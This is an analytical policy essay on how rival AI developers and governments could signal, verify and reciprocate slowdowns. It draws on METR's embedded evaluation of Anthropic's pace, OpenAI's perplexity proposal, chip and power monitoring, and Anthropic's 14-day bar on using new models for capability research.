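A simplified example, again with invented numbers, shows how labs' past behavior could affect whether they slow. Suppose each of two rival labs will slow alone only if it puts the danger at 80% or more, but will slow alongside the other at 40%. If both are racing when the evidence points to a 60% danger, each expects the other to carry on, so neither slows. If both were already slowing, 60% would be enough for them to continue. One lab could break the deadlock by slowing first, since its rival then needs only 40%. But it would have to act at 60%, below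 its own threshold for slowing alone, and the rival would have to believe both the evidence and the slowdown. GRIT addresses a similar situation.

The second result is that a lab can undermine trust in all the shared evidence if it releases only its most alarming findings to make the warning seem more severe. In the model, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself. An initiator would therefore do better to publish its test, including the runs in which nothing went wrong, and let rivals try it on their own AI models. But publishing a test for dangerous abilities may help someone build them.

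Convincing a rival that the danger is real may not be enough to slow it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a winner-takes-all race and concludes that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that everyone can see, would change little unless it also changed the payoffs, for example by making developers liable for damage. It could even speed up the race if each developer thinks itself more careful than its rival. A developer that puts its own chance of causing a catastrophe at 10% and its rival's at 20% believes it makes the world safer by winning, and winning seems more urgent the worse the catastrophe looks. To slow such a rival, an initiator has to persuade it that both can slow down, as well as that the danger is real.

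### A rival that expects bad faith

The tests for sincerity are useless against a rival that has an unfavourable explanation for every result. *The Belief System and National Images*, a 1962 study by the political scientist Ole Holsti, found this habit in the public statements of the American secretary of state John Foster Dulles. Dulles noticed when Soviet behaviour became less hostile, but he attributed the change to weakness or failure, and his general opinion of the Soviet Union did not improve. When Moscow announced in 1956 that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million, Dulles remarked that he would rather have the men on guard duty than making atomic bombs. Scholars call this an "inherent bad faith" model of an opponent. Someone who holds it takes hostile acts as confirmation and friendly ones as evidence of weakness or a trick.

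Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) gives a more general account. People fit new evidence to what they already believe. Jervis thought this was often reasonable, because single events are ambiguous and nobody could function if they constantly reconsidered everything, but it means people notice too late when an opponent has changed. He also found that people see more planning in an opponent's behaviour than there is. If one of a developer's executives calls for a slowdown and another launches a product the same week, a rival might mistake the lack of coordination for deliberate deception.

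A rival with a bad-faith model believes that an insincere developer is just as likely as a sincere one to take any step it sees, so no step changes its mind. An initiator could find out whether it faces such a rival by asking, before it acts, which step would be convincing. If the rival names one, the initiator can consider taking it, but still has to refuse if the step demands too much of it. If the rival can't name any, it is unlikely to respond to small gestures. CSET makes a related suggestion, that governments use talks and simulated crises with competitor nations to clarify each side's assumptions.

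Officials sometimes rule out reciprocation before anyone has offered it. According to Axios, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He may have had good evidence for his prediction about China, but his remark also affects how Chinese observers interpret an American company's call for restraint. CSET warns that several signals sent at once can contradict one another. An observer in Beijing who expects bad faith could conclude that the company is offering restraint while its government secures the lead.

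### Brundage's case for research on credible signals

Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, argues in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that governments and companies should treat credible signals as a research problem. In the essay, written before the American election of November 2024, he asks what would convince outsiders that a developer is not a significant danger to third parties. They would need high confidence that the developer won't cause a catastrophe by accident or let others steal the means to cause one, that its statements about risks and uses are complete and accurate, and that it does not plan deliberate harm. They would also need to be able to see any change of plan early enough to respond.

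Brundage expects parties to cut more corners if they lack evidence that their rivals are being careful, because each fears losing to a careless one. This evidence is hard to supply because the same AI system can do harmless and harmful work, and the information that would settle the question may expose trade secrets, private data or security weaknesses. Volkswagen was able to cheat on emissions tests even though cars are much simpler than AI systems. Brundage is encouraged by nuclear and chemical weapons inspections, in which inspectors visit sensitive sites under rules that protect other secrets.

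Brundage proposes working out what outsiders need to know, tracking large stocks of computing power, and letting rivals exchange information gradually as trust grows. His most distinctive idea is a worldwide system of rewards for people who report false claims, modelled on the American financial regulator's payments to whistleblowers. This would help address the suspicion that a developer is continuing paused research under another name, because the staff doing the work are the most likely to know. If they could earn a large sum by exposing a fake pause, a developer that announced one would be taking a risk that an honest developer would not. Brundage accepts that a carelessly designed system could tempt people to invent breaches, or to leak dangerous technology when reporting real ones.

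He also wants well-publicised trials, and cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Such trials don't require either side to slow down first, so rivals that distrust each other could start with them.

Brundage's notion of benign development is narrower than what mutual slowing requires because it leaves out economic harm. A developer could satisfy every item on his list and still drive its competitors out of business, or its country's economy could still outgrow a rival's. Evidence that a developer satisfied the list would give a rival less reason to race if the rival feared an accident or an attack, but not if it was racing for market share. Brundage adds that a decisive signal may require a party to restrict itself more than it is willing to accept.

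## Can rivals tell whether a developer has slowed?

A developer that says it has slowed may mean that it has released no new model or started no large training run. It may also mean that it spends less computing power on making its models more capable, or that its models are improving more slowly. A rival needs different evidence for each claim, because any of them can be true while the others are false.

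| Claim | What a rival can see from outside | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| No new release | Launch dates and the abilities of the models on sale | Finished models that the company uses internally |
| No large training run | Data-centre construction, cooling equipment, power supply | What the chips are doing |
| Less computing power spent on capabilities | Chip purchases, cloud contracts, total spending | How the company divides its chips between research, training, safety work and customers |
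| Slower improvement | Benchmark scores of released models, hiring, published research | Scores of unreleased models, better algorithms, research done with AI |

Anyone can check the first claim, but it is poor evidence for the rest. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three models it had not released, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. A rival that watched only product launches would have missed all three.

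Large training runs are harder to hide because the chips use a lot of power and give off heat. Analysts can estimate a site's power capacity from building permits and satellite images of its cooling equipment. But a site that trains a model in March may serve customers in April with no outward change. A grid operator has better data for telling the two apart, because in pre-training the chips work in step and their power use rises and falls together, whereas customers' demand follows the working day. The difference is less clear in later training, because in much of it the model generates answers as it does for customers.

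The third claim depends on the company's internal records. Suppose a developer uses 50,000 chips to serve customers and 50,000 to build better models, and promises to cut the latter to 40,000. It could keep or break that promise without changing its purchases, buildings or electricity bill.

Even a real cut in computing power may not slow progress for long. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer that halved its computing power would regain its earlier level of performance after about eight months of better algorithms.

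Hiring is an ambiguous sign of how fast a developer's AI is improving, because a company that recruits fewer researchers may be slowing down or may be handing their work to AI. Code counts are not much clearer. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming each line was as good as before, Kwa (2026) inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' productivity there, but some of his colleagues disagreed.

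### What inside access showed at Anthropic

Kwa works for METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. In November 2026, METR published the closest outside look so far at a frontier developer's pace. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

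The evaluators saw nearly everything that the table above lists as hidden. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces METR's list, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency, the computing power used in each kind of training, headcount, code counts, and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information that it considered too sensitive.

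For its main measurement, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR found that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had therefore made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier rate.

Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of method, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says the figure may be too high because the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and because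 progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that about 80% of it came from using AI in research. A rival counting Anthropic's chips would therefore have had little sign of the acceleration.

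METR's access also showed that what Anthropic published differed from what it believed. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

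Amodei called for a slower pace on 12 September, in the middle of the assessment. METR's finding is awkward for Anthropic in light of that call, but it doesn't show that the company broke a promise. Amodei was asking developers to slow, and METR's figure covers a whole year, of which only the last few weeks came after his essay, so it can't show whether Anthropic changed pace afterwards. Training did continue, since one of the three unreleased models finished its run in September or October.

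METR's full report ran to about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, it said, the information could help other developers go faster. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on the removed evidence, which they did.

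Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in a statement printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though he thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to achieve it and so increase the risks METR was worried about. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis, and said that METR's review was separate from the company's offer to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing access.

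For graduated reciprocation, the width of METR's interval may matter more than its central estimate. A developer that delays all its work by two weeks in a year slows by about 4%, which would lower a speed-up of 1.9 to about 1.8, well inside METR's range of 1.5 to 2.8. Even with eleven weeks inside the company and a year of data, METR could not have detected a slowdown that small in the rate of improvement. A dated promise about a particular training run would be much easier to check.

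### Perplexity as a measure of pace

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argues that developers should compare how well their models predict text, and agree not to pass certain values until they can better understand and monitor the models. A company could publish this measure without revealing how it achieved the result.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity summarises the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. Suppose that for four tokens in a row these were 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Multiplied together they make 1/64, and the perplexity is

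64<sup>1/4</sup> ≈ 2.83.

This is the uncertainty of a choice among 2.83 equally likely tokens. Researchers usually report its logarithm, here 1.04, which equals the average of −ln *p* over the four tokens. Lower is better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score 0.

Pachocki published log-perplexities for OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 onwards. The last two columns of this table show conversions of some of them, assuming he used natural logarithms, the usual choice.

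| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began solving open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further major capabilities | 0.70 to 0.68 | 2.01 to 1.97 | 50 to 51% |

The changes look small, but Pachocki associates them with very large differences in what the models could do. He says nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which value. This supports setting a limit that applies before anyone has identified the danger, but it also makes the right value hard to choose. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set neither a first limit nor a date.

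Perplexity has an advantage over counting chips because it falls when a developer finds a better pre-training algorithm, even if the developer's computing power stays the same. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who thought perplexity was a better basis for pacing than computing power for this reason.

Comparing companies is much harder. OpenAI measured its models on part of its own internal code, which no competitor can use. A model trained mostly on code would also do better on that test than an equally capable model trained mostly on books. Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total log-loss of 200 (the sum of −ln *p* over the passage). If one company's system splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other's into 200,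 the first reports a loss of 0.80 per token and the second 1.00. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, and a neutral body could keep a secret test passage for everyone. That body would still need to confirm that each company had submitted its newest model.

OpenAI's GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and thezvi reports a concern that the published series may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of the measurement.

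More seriously, perplexity leaves out improvements made after pre-training. Modern models often write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which greatly improves their results in mathematics and programming. Pachocki acknowledges that this does not lower perplexity. As thezvi points out, OpenAI's perplexity series hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later, although the later model was far more capable. A limit set in 2023 slightly below GPT-4's value would have permitted most of that progress. Companies that agreed to limit only perplexity could still race in the later stages of training.

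The same drop in score also removes a larger share of the avoidable error as scores approach the unknown floor set by the randomness of the text. If that floor were 0.60, a fall from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half of the avoidable error, and a further fall of 0.05 would remove half of the remainder. A developer could therefore report steadily smaller improvements while its models kept advancing at the same rate.

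OpenAI's curve falls steeply in 2026, which Pachocki attributes mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation. METR guessed that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration. The two companies may really differ, but they also measured different things, and neither outsiders nor competitors have the data to tell whether the difference is real. OpenAI's figures are also self-reported for now, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* found no comparable figures from any other developer.

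### How states could check each other

A company can invite an evaluator that its competitors also trust. The United States and China have no such evaluator, and each would expect the other to try to deceive its inspectors. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) therefore recommend several largely independent layers, so that a cheat would have to defeat all of them. They describe six: security features inside AI chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to the chips, and three methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. They warn that many of the technical methods still have to be built or tested against attack.

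| Layer | What it can reveal | How ready is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | How many advanced chips exist and who bought them | Partly usable now; weak on older and smuggled chips |
| Satellite and power monitoring | Large data centres and their approximate capacity | Usable now |
| Whistleblowers and intelligence | Hidden sites, false records, secret orders | Usable now, but unpredictable |
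| Inspectors | Equipment, records and staff at declared sites | Usable once governments agree on access |
| Location checks on chips | Roughly where a chip is | Early versions exist |
| On-chip records and attached monitors | What a chip has been computing | Probably years from reliable use against a hostile state |

Chip accounting is possible because only a handful of companies can make the most advanced chips, the memory they use and the machines that print them. Inspectors could count chips as they leave the factory and later check that they are still where their owners say. This accounting works less well for a country that makes its own chips in factories closed to outsiders.

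A location check uses a trusted server to send a coded message to a chip and time the reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres from the server. In December 2025 Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, said it had built optional software that indicates which country a chip is in. Knowing a chip's location doesn't reveal whether it is training a forbidden model.

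To check what chips compute, inspectors could attach recorders to the cables between them, then rerun randomly chosen pieces of work on a small computer that both sides trust. If the owner has declared the work honestly, the results will match the recordings. If 5% of the pieces are falsely declared, the chance that 100 random checks miss all of them is 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6%. If only 1% are falsely declared, the chance rises to about 37%. Spot checks are therefore much better at finding large diversions than small ones.

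The owner of the data centre controls the building, the power and the cables, and has months to tamper with any recorder. Engineers have to make recorders that reveal tampering and that both governments believe contain no hidden means of spying. Developing them is probably the slowest part of the work, and there is little commercial incentive to speed it up.

### Proving that no secret project exists

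All the methods for checking chips and records work best at sites inspectors know about. A state that declared ten data centres could open all of them to inspectors and still be training a model at an eleventh. Its rival can find evidence of a secret project, but no inspection can directly show that there isn't one.

Smuggling gives some idea of how much computing power might be hidden from rivals. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. At about 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, 140,000 chips would need nearly 200 megawatts. A single site of that size would be easy to spot from the air, but twenty 10-megawatt sites would look like ordinary commercial data centres. Linking them for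 one training run would reduce efficiency.

Better algorithms make hidden projects harder to find each year. If the computing power needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a project that needs 100,000 chips today will need 12,500 in two years. A treaty that allowed unmonitored sites below a fixed size would slowly become useless unless the limit fell too. Research on algorithms may need only a small team and a modest number of chips, which satellites would not detect.

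Large secret projects employ many people and tend to be discovered eventually, but discovery can take 15 years, and an AI project might need only one. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then ran a huge secret programme to make them. Western governments learned much of what they knew about it from scientists who defected, starting in 1989. By contrast, Iran's hidden enrichment plant at Natanz became public in 2002, while it was still under construction.

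Failure to find anything is still evidence, and its strength depends on how good the search was. Suppose a state thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival has a secret project, and that its intelligence services would have found one 70% of the time. If they find nothing, the chance falls to

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) = 7%.

Suppose a state thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival is hiding an AI project. If its searches would find such a project only 30% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance only to about 15%. A rival that wants others to believe it has slowed therefore has a reason to make itself easier to search, for example by protecting whistleblowers or letting inspectors visit suspicious sites at short notice. But few states would readily let a rival's inspectors into a military site, even if nothing was hidden there.

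### Showing the pace without giving away the method

The most convincing evidence about a developer's pace is often also the most useful to its competitors. Records of which algorithm improved a model, and by how much, would let a rival's experts judge whether progress had slowed, but would also let the rival copy the algorithm. McCandlish's defence of the redactions is reasonable on this point, since a disclosure that speeds up every other developer defeats its own purpose. But Anthropic also has commercial reasons to keep this information secret, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed to the redactions.

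Developers can partly address this problem by publishing their pace of progress while withholding its causes. METR's figure of 1.9 and OpenAI's perplexities give competitors some idea of what is possible but don't show how to achieve it. Pachocki accepted that publishing would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. That carries a risk, because a competitor that learns it is further behind than it thought may speed up rather than feel reassured.

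An evaluator could instead answer narrow questions that both sides agreed on beforehand. It might confirm that a company started no pre-training run above a certain size between two dates, and publish nothing else. The answer would reveal very little about methods, and the evaluator could be far more confident in it than METR was in its estimate of a rate. Competitors would still have to trust the evaluator. OpenAI might accept METR, which has tested its models for years. A Chinese developer would have less reason to trust an American nonprofit that relies on American companies for access, so an international arrangement would probably need evaluators from both countries.

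### How much certainty is enough?

A small step can be worth answering even when the rival seriously doubts that it is real. In the earlier example, a trial step was worthwhile if it had more than a 10% chance of leading to mutual slowing. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that an announced delay is real and that, if it is, a small step in reply has a 30% chance of leading to mutual slowing. The combined chance is 15%, so the reply is worth making. The rival does not need to rule out a secret project first, because if it is wrong, it will have taken only one small step.

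A lasting agreement needs enough detection to make cheating unprofitable. Take the repeated prisoner's dilemma again, in which a party gains 1 point by racing while the other slows, and loses 2 points in every later round once the other finds out and races too. Let *r* be the chance that there is another round, and *d* the chance that a breach comes to light. The average number of later rounds is *r*/(1 − *r*), so cheating doesn't pay if

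*d* ≥ (1 − *r*)/(2*r*).

If there is a 90% chance of another round, a detection rate of about 6% is enough to sustain the agreement, because a cheat has so much to lose. If the chance is 50%, the detection rate must also be 50%. If the chance of another round is below one in three, even perfect detection fails. Modest verification may therefore be enough for an agreement between companies that expect to keep releasing models for years, but not for a treaty between states that expect the next model to settle the contest.

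Detection has to come early enough for a rival to respond. For example, if a secret project takes 12 months and has a 10% chance of being discovered each month, a rival has a 72% chance of finding it before it is finished. If the rival needs six months' warning to restart its own programme and catch up, it has to find the project in the first six months, and the chance falls to 47%.

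## Which first steps are cheap to take and easy to reverse?

An initiator rarely knows whether its rival will respond, so its first step should be one it can accept taking even if it gets nothing in return. Four tests can help it choose.

1. What does the step cost if nobody answers?
2. How fast can the initiator undo it?
3. Can rivals see it?
4. Is there an obvious matching step? Osgood advised against demanding a particular response, but a natural counterpart makes an invitation easier to accept and the response easier to recognise. If a rival answers a two-week delay by hiring ten safety researchers, the two sides may never agree on whether that was enough.

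The table applies these tests to nine candidates, the last three of them for governments. The entries are rough judgements.

| Step | Cost if nobody answers | How fast can it be undone? | Can rivals see it? | Obvious matching step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish incident reports | Embarrassment, perhaps lawsuits | At once, but published reports stay public | Yes, except for what the company leaves out | The same kind of report |
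| Let a rival test released models | The rival learns their weak points | At once | Yes, the rival runs the tests | The same access in return |
| Admit outside evaluators | Staff time, some risk of leaks | When the contract allows | Only what the evaluators may publish | The same access |
| Bar a new model from capability research for 14 days | A few days per model | At once | Not without an evaluator | The same bar |
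| Delay a large training run by six weeks | Up to six weeks of progress | The run can start within days, but the lost weeks are gone | Only if the original date was public | An equal delay, if the rival has a run planned |
| Cap the share of computing power used for capabilities | Slower research while the cap lasts | Within days | Not without internal records | The same share |
| Open an incident channel | Almost nothing | At once | Yes | Answering it |
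| Share test methods | Expertise given away | Never, once shared | Yes | Sharing tests in return |
| Declare large training runs | The rival learns their timing and size | Future declarations can stop at once | Partly, from satellites and power data | The same declaration |

Of these steps, only the bar, the delay and the cap directly slow AI development, and they are among the hardest for rivals to see. Rivals can easily see an incident channel, but it doesn't slow development. An initiator may therefore have to make its work more visible before it can usefully slow down.

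### Opening up before slowing down

Incident reports are an easy place to start because some developers already have to write them. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that European law requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Obeying the law reveals little about a developer's intentions, so a developer that wants to signal them would have to publish its reports and include near misses. But it may then look more dangerous than a developer that hides its failures. A common reporting form, proposed along with the first report, would reduce this problem if rivals adopted it.

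Outside evaluators do more to prepare for later steps. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei argued in September that companies would find it easier to set joint standards if permanent evaluators could verify them. But evaluators need real access, and thezvi complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given them the full employee-like access they promised, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect.

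A government could also start alone by registering its large data centres. This would be a first step towards what *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) calls an "Off Switch", the means to monitor and stop dangerous AI work. The paper, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, proposes that countries build the switch first and halt the work later. It argues that even people who doubt the need for a halt should want the ability to order one. Registration would barely slow the government's own AI work, but a rival might see the register as a tool of government control over AI rather than as restraint.

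An incident channel, such as the one the United States and China announced in September 2026, commits neither side to slowing down. Sharing test methods is a slightly larger step. OpenAI has called on the United States to lead work on global technical standards for frontier AI, as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*. The American government has experience to offer, since its testing centre had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. A test for weapons knowledge could help its recipients build weapons, so governments might begin with tests of whether a model obeys its overseers.

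If a government declares that a training run above a certain size will start at a named site in March, a rival can check the declaration against the site's power use. Early declarations that turn out to be accurate make later ones more believable, though they can't rule out an undeclared site.

### The mutual-testing talks

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models in the summer of 2025. Before the results came out, Anthropic restricted OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, according to SQ Magazine, but OpenAI (2025) and Anthropic still published their findings on the same day. An open dispute therefore need not stop rivals from completing this kind of exchange.

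In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported talks on a more formal arrangement. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* describes a legally binding agreement that would give each company access to the other's commercial models through an API, the connection that customers' software uses. Neither company would keep the other's data. The agreement would have excluded unreleased models, according to AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic*.

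Accounts of how the talks turned out differ. Mint described the companies as still negotiating, while AzerNEWS said it was unclear whether they had reached an agreement before OpenAI's security incidents that summer. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) repeats a second-hand claim that the talks reached the contract stage and that the companies then abandoned them for unknown reasons.

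Ehsan suggests three obstacles to companies testing each other's models. The tester learns where a rival's model fails, which is commercially valuable. The tester could also train a cheaper imitation on the model's answers, which is called distillation. And if a company releases a model after a rival has warned of a danger, the warning may be used against the company in court. The proposed terms partly dealt with the first two obstacles, since the models were already on sale and the testers would have kept no data.

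The legal risk is harder to remove, but it could make the step more informative, because a company that intends to ignore warnings has more to fear from receiving them than one that intends to act on them. Careful companies still face some risk, since they can disagree with a warning in good faith and later lose in court.

Even a successful agreement would have revealed little about how fast each company was developing AI, because tests of commercial models come after the decision to release them and don't show what a company is training next. Negotiating also let each company wait for the other. Under GRIT, one company would instead invite its rival to test its models without asking for the same in return.

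Competition law may be a bigger obstacle once companies move from testing to slowing. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said in September that the company needed no antitrust exemption to work with Anthropic and Google on safety, as Digi.no reported in *OpenAI samarbeider med Anthropic og Google om KI-sikkerhet*. Amodei was less confident about pacing, and wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". Exchanging safety results is easier to defend than agreeing to release fewer products. A company that delays its own model without an agreement faces less legal risk. But American regulators have sometimes challenged public invitations to competitors to raise prices, so the company would need legal advice on how to word an invitation to slow down.

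### Making a new model wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced a small step that any developer could copy. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making later models more capable. Work on safety, security and compliance may continue. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps build a better one, which then does the same. Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and treats the 14-day restriction as a first step towards the law he wants.

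That law would make every frontier developer wait longer. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic may lengthen its own 14-day wait over time. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that a government agency could extend the legally required wait significantly, and that safety and compliance work would have narrow exemptions.

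The bar costs much less than a pause of the same length because researchers can go on using the previous model. Suppose the new model would make capability research *g* times as fast as the old one does. A wait of *w* days then sets the research back by

*w*(1 − 1/*g*) days.

| Speed of research with the new model, compared with the old | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
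| 1.2 times | 2.3 days lost | 10 days lost | 15 days lost |
| 2 times | 7 days lost | 30 days lost | 45 days lost |
| 10 times | 12.6 days lost | 54 days lost | 81 days lost |

A developer therefore loses little from the 14-day rule while its models add little to research, but it loses more as they take over the work, so the rule becomes a larger step without anyone renegotiating it. If each model had to be built by the one before, a 14-day wait would still allow up to 26 generations a year, compared with six for a 60-day wait and four for a 90-day wait. Fourteen days may be enough to start an exchange between rivals, but it would only weakly limit fully automated research.

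Anthropic's 14-day bar requires little sacrifice, can be reversed quickly and is easy for other developers to match, but outsiders can't easily see whether the company is keeping to it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, points out that the company decides what counts as capability work and what counts as safety work, and that the essay doesn't provide for anyone to check the 14 days or publish a log of how staff used the model. Because the 14 days start when training officially ends, a developer might also get around the bar by using a nearly finished version for research before then. An evaluator with access to the usage records could check both the 14 days and any earlier use. Anthropic could also turn the bar into graduated reciprocation by promising to wait 28 days once another developer has waited 14.

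### Losing time and losing ground

A developer that resumes work can return to its earlier speed, but it doesn't recover the lost time, and a delay loses more progress when research is moving quickly. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at twice its earlier pace. At that rate, a six-week delay loses as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have before. A developer loses less progress if its other research continues, as Anthropic's did during its delay.

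Some losses continue after a pause ends. If a developer cancels an order for chips, a rival may buy them, and if it gives up an electricity contract, it may wait years for another. Researchers who leave during a pause may take their knowledge to a competitor. A company also can't take back a method it has published. A first step should therefore leave chips, power and staff in place and avoid giving rivals anything they can keep.

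A cap on computing power looks easy to reverse by this standard, but it has to specify whether it limits a share of the developer's chips or an absolute number. Suppose a developer with 100,000 chips uses half of them to build better models and promises to reduce that share to 40%. If it owns 200,000 chips a year later, it can use 80,000 for that work, 60% more than before, without breaking its promise. An absolute cap would prevent this but would be harder for a fast-growing company to accept. UA.News reports that Amodei prefers limits tied to what a model can do over limits on the computing used to build better models. Under the limits he prefers, a rival would have to trust tests of a model's abilities instead of chip records.

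### Why the safest steps prove the least

An honest developer that can end its slowdown at any time is protected if its rival doesn't respond. The same freedom lets a dishonest developer speed up again as soon as the rival has slowed. A promise that the developer can't withdraw would reassure the rival, but it would bind an honest developer even if nobody else slowed.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer loses 1 point for each week it slows alone, and its rival takes four weeks to respond. An exploiter values the chance to race while the rival slows at 15 points. If it can end its own slowdown at any time, it loses 4 points, gains 15 and comes out 11 ahead, so it benefits from imitating a sincere developer. If its promise binds it for 26 weeks, it can't race when the rival slows, and most of that gain disappears.

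Now suppose the developer is sincere and values mutual slowing at 10. If the rival responds, it is 6 points better off with either kind of promise. If the rival doesn't, a developer that can stop loses 4, while one bound for 26 weeks loses 26. Let *p* be the chance of a response. The reversible step is worth taking if

6*p* > 4(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 40%.

The binding step is worth taking only if

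6*p* > 26(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 81%.

A rival is more likely to respond to a binding step than to a reversible one because the binding step is more convincing. But even if making the step binding raised the chance of a response from 45% to 75%, the initiator would still do better with the reversible step.

One way round this is to take many small steps, as Osgood recommended, although a patient exploiter can copy them all. Small steps also take time. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* suggests lengthening the delay before each release by two weeks at a time, up to 12 weeks. A developer that would otherwise release a model every five weeks would have gaps of 7, 9, 11, 13, 15 and 17 weeks. The full sequence would take 72 weeks, which may be too slow if AI research is accelerating.

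An automatic deadline limits the loss from a longer step. A developer could announce a slowdown that ends after three months unless a rival joins. The rival would have a reason to join before the deadline, and the developer could resume its normal pace without appearing to break its word. But an indifferent rival can just wait, and a hostile one may see the deadline as an ultimatum. If the developer extends the slowdown anyway, rivals will take the next deadline less seriously. Gorbachev extended his nuclear test moratorium several times, and the United States kept testing.

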